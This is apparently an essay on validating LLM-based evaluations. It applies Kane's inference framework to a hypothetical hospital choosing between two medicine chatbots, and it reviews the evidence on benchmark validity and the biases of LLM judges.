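*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats the reasoning from a test to a decision as an argument made of several inferences. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains four of them using tests of medical skill. The first goes from the performance an examiner watches to a score. The second goes from that score to the expected score, which is roughly the average over all the tasks and examiners the test could have included. The third goes from the expected score to a claim about how the person performs in real life, and the fourth goes from that claim to a decision, such as whether to grant a licence.

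| Inference | What has to hold | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from performance to score | The score correctly records the quality in question | Preferences for length or position; raters who could not check; judges that missed removed hedges; scoring errors that differed between conditions |
| Generalisation: from score to expected score | Other questions, raters and runs would give about the same result | Publishing the luckiest of several test results on Arena |
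| Extrapolation: from expected score to a claim about the world | The score reflects the property in the claim | Treating satisfaction as success, votes as ability, or one Llama 4 version's score as another's |
| Decision: from claim to action | The claim is a good enough reason to act | Releasing the GPT-4o update because users liked it; choosing between two agents too similar for the judge to rank |

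(In machine learning, "generalisation" usually refers to how well a model handles new data, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out. Kane's term is closer to whether a result would be reproducible.)

Rerunning an evaluation and adding raters both test generalisation, which mostly held in the eight cases. The failures were mainly in scoring and extrapolation, which those checks barely test.

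A wrong question can count as a failure of either scoring or extrapolation. If the trip-planning judge's score was supposed to record hallucinations, the scoring failed. If it was supposed to record contradictions, the scoring was mostly fine, and the mistake was treating contradictions as hallucinations. In practice, it helps to check whether the evaluator answered its question correctly. If it did, the question or the claim has to change. Otherwise, the evaluator needs fixing.

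Cook and Hatala give an example of an argument that fails only at the decision. The PSA blood test for prostate cancer is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because many men without cancer have raised levels, the results lead to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't improve the outcome. The test is still useful for monitoring men after treatment.

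*The interpretation-use argument* notes that Kane's inferences are examples rather than a checklist, so an evaluation may need more or fewer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts them to machine learning and recommends looking for the weakest inference, because a single failure can invalidate the conclusion even if everything else holds.

### A procedure, worked through on a medical chatbot

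Suppose a hospital is choosing between two chatbots, A and B, to answer patients' questions about medicines. Each chatbot answers the same 200 questions, and an LLM judge decides whether each answer is helpful. The judge approves 170 of A's answers (85%) and 150 of B's (75%). When the hospital runs the judge again, 97% of the verdicts stay the same. The hospital is about to conclude that A is safer. (These numbers, and the others about the hospital, are invented.)

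The first two steps below take little effort, and most of the later ones reuse labels collected in the third. A team can stop as soon as it finds a fault it has to fix anyway.

### 1. Write the claim as a sentence that could be false

"A is safer" is too vague to test. The hospital rewrites it as "Of the answers our patients would receive, a smaller share of A's than of B's contain an error that could harm the patient." This takes an hour of discussion and reveals a mismatch, because the judge decided whether answers were helpful, not whether they contained harmful errors. The new wording also means the hospital must use questions from its own patients, but it can't show whether the claim is true.

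It helps to decide in advance which results would count against the claim. Before re-scoring the trip-planning outputs, Rodrigues wrote down what the paper would conclude from each possible result. The original headline would stand only if the effect on asserted errors was clearly positive and at least three quarters of its original size. Rodrigues expected a smaller increase, of about 0.07 to 0.08, but found no increase. Having the plan left less room to explain the result away, although a plan in a private repository is weaker evidence than a public one.

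### 2. Ask whether the evaluator could know the answer

The hospital's judge sees only the question and the chatbot's answer. A pharmacist spends an hour or two reviewing 20 medication errors from past complaints and finds that 12 cannot be recognised without a list of the patient's other medicines. This suggests that the judge is an unsuitable evaluator.

A convincing explanation from the judge may not reflect how it reached its verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues note that studies of judges' explanations checked whether the explanations were coherent or consistent, but not whether they were accurate in this sense. Passing this step doesn't prove much either, because an evaluator with all the evidence may still ignore it.

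### 3. Change the evaluator, then the criterion

Two pharmacists with access to the patients' records now assess all 400 answers. The pharmacists and the judge each mark whether an answer is helpful and, separately, whether it is free of harmful errors. Each difference is A's percentage minus B's.

| Evaluator | Helpful: A | Helpful: B | Difference | No harmful errors: A | No harmful errors: B | Difference |
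|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 85% | 75% | +10 | 93% | 88% | +5 |
| Pharmacists | 74% | 66% | +8 | 80% | 88% | −8 |

If the hospital had changed only the evaluator, it would have compared +10 with +8 and probably decided the judge was fine. Changing the question as well shows that the pharmacists consider A more helpful but B safer, so the original question was wrong for this claim. The judge still favours A when asked about errors, so it is also a poor evaluator for the right question.

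A large change in the result suggests that the criterion is mismatched if only the question changed, or that the evaluator is mismatched if only the evaluator changed. All four combinations of question and evaluator are needed because an evaluator can be good at one question and bad at another. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports such a difference for replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The majority verdict of three LLM judges agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74 overall, but kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion.

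This is the most expensive step because, at five minutes per answer, the pharmacists need about 33 hours to go through the 400 answers once. Replacing the judge with another language model would be much cheaper, but the results would be harder to interpret. If scores change, the new judge may be more capable, have different biases, or do better on certain kinds of material. The software may also process its replies differently. Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity." In one of their experiments, the software treated an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Even with human experts, a disagreement alone can't show who is right.

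### 4. Regress the scores on suspected irrelevant features

A's answers average 260 words and B's average 140. The hospital fits a regression that predicts the judge's approval from the pharmacists' verdict on helpfulness and the length of the answer. Approval is 35 percentage points more likely when the pharmacists found the answer helpful, and 6 points more likely for every 100 extra words. The predicted difference between the chatbots is:

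(0.35 × 8) + (6 × 1.2) = 2.8 + 7.2 = 10 points

The judge's 10-point difference was close to the pharmacists' 8 points mostly by coincidence, because 7.2 of the 10 points came from length. A sizeable coefficient like this one suggests that the judge prefers something irrelevant.

The analysis takes an afternoon once the pharmacists' labels exist. Without those labels, the length coefficient would also include the effect of any useful content in the longer answers. The regression can't detect a preference that the pharmacists share, or one for a feature that nobody measured.

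### 5. Test matched edits

A pharmacist takes 50 sound answers and makes two copies of each, one with a harmful error, such as a wrong dose, and one with only the wording changed. When asked about errors, the judge changes its verdict on 19 of the 50 harmful copies and 4 of the 50 reworded ones, so it does respond to errors but misses 31. The hospital then gives the judge the patient's list of medicines and a drug reference. With these, the judge changes its verdict on 41 harmful copies and 5 reworded ones, so most of the misses came from a lack of evidence.

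Frequent changes in an evaluation's results after harmless edits suggest an irrelevant preference, while too few changes after harmful edits suggest an unsuitable evaluator. Someone has to check that the edits have their intended effect, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did. One type of edit was supposed to turn a single observation into a general truth, but the annotators judged that only 58% of these edits made the claim stronger. Chen and colleagues called a type of edit unmeasurable and left it out if the annotators' average agreement on it fell below 75%. That seems better than reporting a number with a wide interval, which would still imply that there was something definite to measure.

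One can also damage a whole system and see whether its score falls. When Bodhwani and colleagues did this to customer-service agents, the success rate fell from 66% to 5%, while satisfaction fell much less.

Artificial damage may be easier or harder to notice than real faults. Most of the degraded agents failed because their conversations were cut short, so a free check of whether each conversation had finished ranked these agents about as well as a paid judge did (a correlation of 0.87 with success, compared with 0.80). But this check would miss nearly all the failures of the ordinary agents, whose conversations mostly ended normally. Likewise, the hospital can't use its planted errors to learn how many real errors the judge would catch.

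### 6. Compare the scores with a verified outcome and its base rate

The pharmacists' verdicts, which they checked against the patients' records, are the closest thing the hospital has to a verified outcome. The pharmacists found harmful errors in 64 of the 400 answers (16%). The judge had originally approved 320 answers as helpful, and 50 of those (15.6%) contained harmful errors, compared with 14 of the 80 it rejected (17.5%). So the judge's approval made almost no difference to the chance of a harmful error, as with satisfaction in the customer-service study. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 9 percentage points, so a modest relationship is still possible.

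A result like this shows that the score is weak evidence about the claim, but it doesn't show why. The problem may be the question, the evaluator or both, and step 3 is how to tell which. The cost of getting such a result depends on whether the outcome already exists. A database can record thousands of refunds for almost nothing, but the hospital would have had to pay its pharmacists again if it hadn't kept the labels from step 3.

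### 7. Measure the scoring error separately in each condition

The hospital might now keep the judge from step 3, without the extra documents, and ask it about errors. Before relying on the judge's answers, the hospital compares them with the pharmacists' labels for each chatbot.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with harmful errors | 40 | 24 |
| Harmful answers the judge flagged | 10 | 14 |
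| Sound answers the judge flagged | 4 | 10 |
| Error rate according to the judge | 7% | 12% |
| Error rate according to the pharmacists | 20% | 12% |
| Signed error of the judge (points) | −13 | 0 |

The judge's rate for B is correct only because its ten misses and ten false alarms cancel out. It misses three quarters of A's harmful errors, so its rate for A is lower than its rate for B, although A makes more of these errors. Its verdicts match the pharmacists' on 86.5% of the 400 answers, but Cohen's kappa is 0.40 because most answers contain no harmful error. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions a real study with a similar gap, where raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

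If the signed errors differ between conditions, the comparison is wrong even when overall agreement is high. This check can't show why they differ. Perhaps mistakes are harder to spot in A's longer answers, but the hospital would need another experiment to find out.

Checking each condition can be cheap if language models provide the labels. Rodrigues's three judges re-scored 1,832 outputs for $2.71 in total, although no person has confirmed their labels. The re-scoring was possible only because the later experiment had kept the agents' outputs. The runs behind the first version of the paper had saved only the judge's summaries.

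One can sometimes also calculate the largest false effect the scorer could produce. In the trip-planning study, the booking agent's wrong city affected two of the six facts, and the other two agents wrote five eighths of the outputs. If those two agents reported the wrong city in all of their outputs without treating it as true, the hallucination score would rise by 2/6 × 5/8, or 0.208. The judges attributed an increase of 0.204 to such reports, so the scoring error was close to its maximum.

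The hospital's original claim now looks false. A's rate of harmful errors is 8 points higher than B's, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 15. The evaluation had all four faults: the judge preferred long answers, lacked the patients' records and answered a question about helpfulness, and the hospital wanted a conclusion about safety. The pharmacists still found A more helpful, so the hospital might reasonably try to correct A's errors before choosing B. The hospital still doesn't know what patients would do with either chatbot's advice.

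### How common the problem is

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, the test questions came only from easily available data, and another 27.0% used such data in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

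These figures describe what researchers did and reported, so they don't show how many benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A benchmark can be valid even if no one has published an argument for its validity, and a published argument can be bad. Bean and colleagues' measurements are also imperfect. When two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, they agreed only moderately, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.524. GPT-4o mini did the initial screening, and the review left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

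The review also mainly covers a different kind of scorer from those in the eight cases. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match with a correct answer, while 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

Chehbouni and colleagues study LLM judges directly, though they draw on commonly cited papers and don't count how often each problem occurs. They identify four assumptions behind the use of these judges: that the judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can scale, and are cheap. Even if a judge is cheap and scales perfectly, its scores may not support any particular claim.

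Correlation with human ratings is weak support for the first assumption, and it can even look artificially high when the human raters were very unsure, according to work that Chehbouni and colleagues cite. On capability, they cite findings that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. In another study, small changes to harmful outputs led some safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless.

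Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability precisely and say what the definition leaves out.
- Measure only that ability, and control for others that affect the score, such as following a required format.
- Choose test questions that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limitations of any data taken from older benchmarks.
- Check whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some questions private.
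- Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors to see whether something other than the intended ability caused them.
- Justify why the benchmark supports the claims made from it.

Bean and colleagues have also published an interactive checklist. Their recommendations cover scoring, generalisation and extrapolation well but are less specific about decisions. As an example, they assess GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics, though models have probably seen some of the questions. They are more cautious about treating the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

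### When no verified outcome exists

Many teams can't check outcomes as the hospital did. The first two steps need no outcome data, and matched edits need only someone who can tell a harmful change from a harmless one. The remaining steps may need only a small sample of outcomes. Bodhwani and colleagues suggest running the expensive check once to learn where the cheap judge is trustworthy. A team would repeat that check when the judge, the simulated users or the set of candidates changes, or when the candidates are very close.

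They don't recommend using the results to correct the judge. When they adjusted its scores for the different customer personalities, its correlation with success rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but fell to 0.68 on personalities not included in that data. For some qualities, such as whether a poem is moving, there may be no outcome to verify. An evaluation can then support little more than a claim about what certain readers think.

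A more fundamental objection is that verified outcomes are proxies too. A database shows whether a refund went through, but not whether the customer had to ask three times, and the hospital's pharmacists can overlook errors. Every measure is imperfect, but a check only needs a standard whose mistakes differ from the evaluator's. If the pharmacists were also less likely to notice errors in long answers, the comparison would understate A's problem.

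We can calculate how wrong the standard would have to be to change the conclusion. For B to have as many harmful errors as A, the pharmacists would have to have missed 16 of B's 40 errors and none of A's. That seems unlikely, especially since B's answers are shorter and presumably easier to check. Missed errors could much more easily account for a difference of one or two points.

### When an imperfect measure is enough

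An imperfect measure can still support some claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. When researchers built a new test set by the same method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore good evidence of which model is better, even though they are poor evidence of how often a model will be right on other images.

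Rankings are safer only when the evaluation's errors affect all the models in roughly the same way. This was true for the image classifiers, but the hospital's judge missed far more of A's mistakes than B's, so it got the ranking wrong. The customer-service judge could rank agents of very different ability but was unreliable when the agents were close in ability.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the decision, and Cook and Hatala argue that tests with higher stakes need more. The hospital should not use its original judge to choose a source of medical advice. But a developer choosing which five of their 20 prompts to examine more closely could accept a judge that misses many errors, as long as it doesn't miss far more under some prompts than under others.
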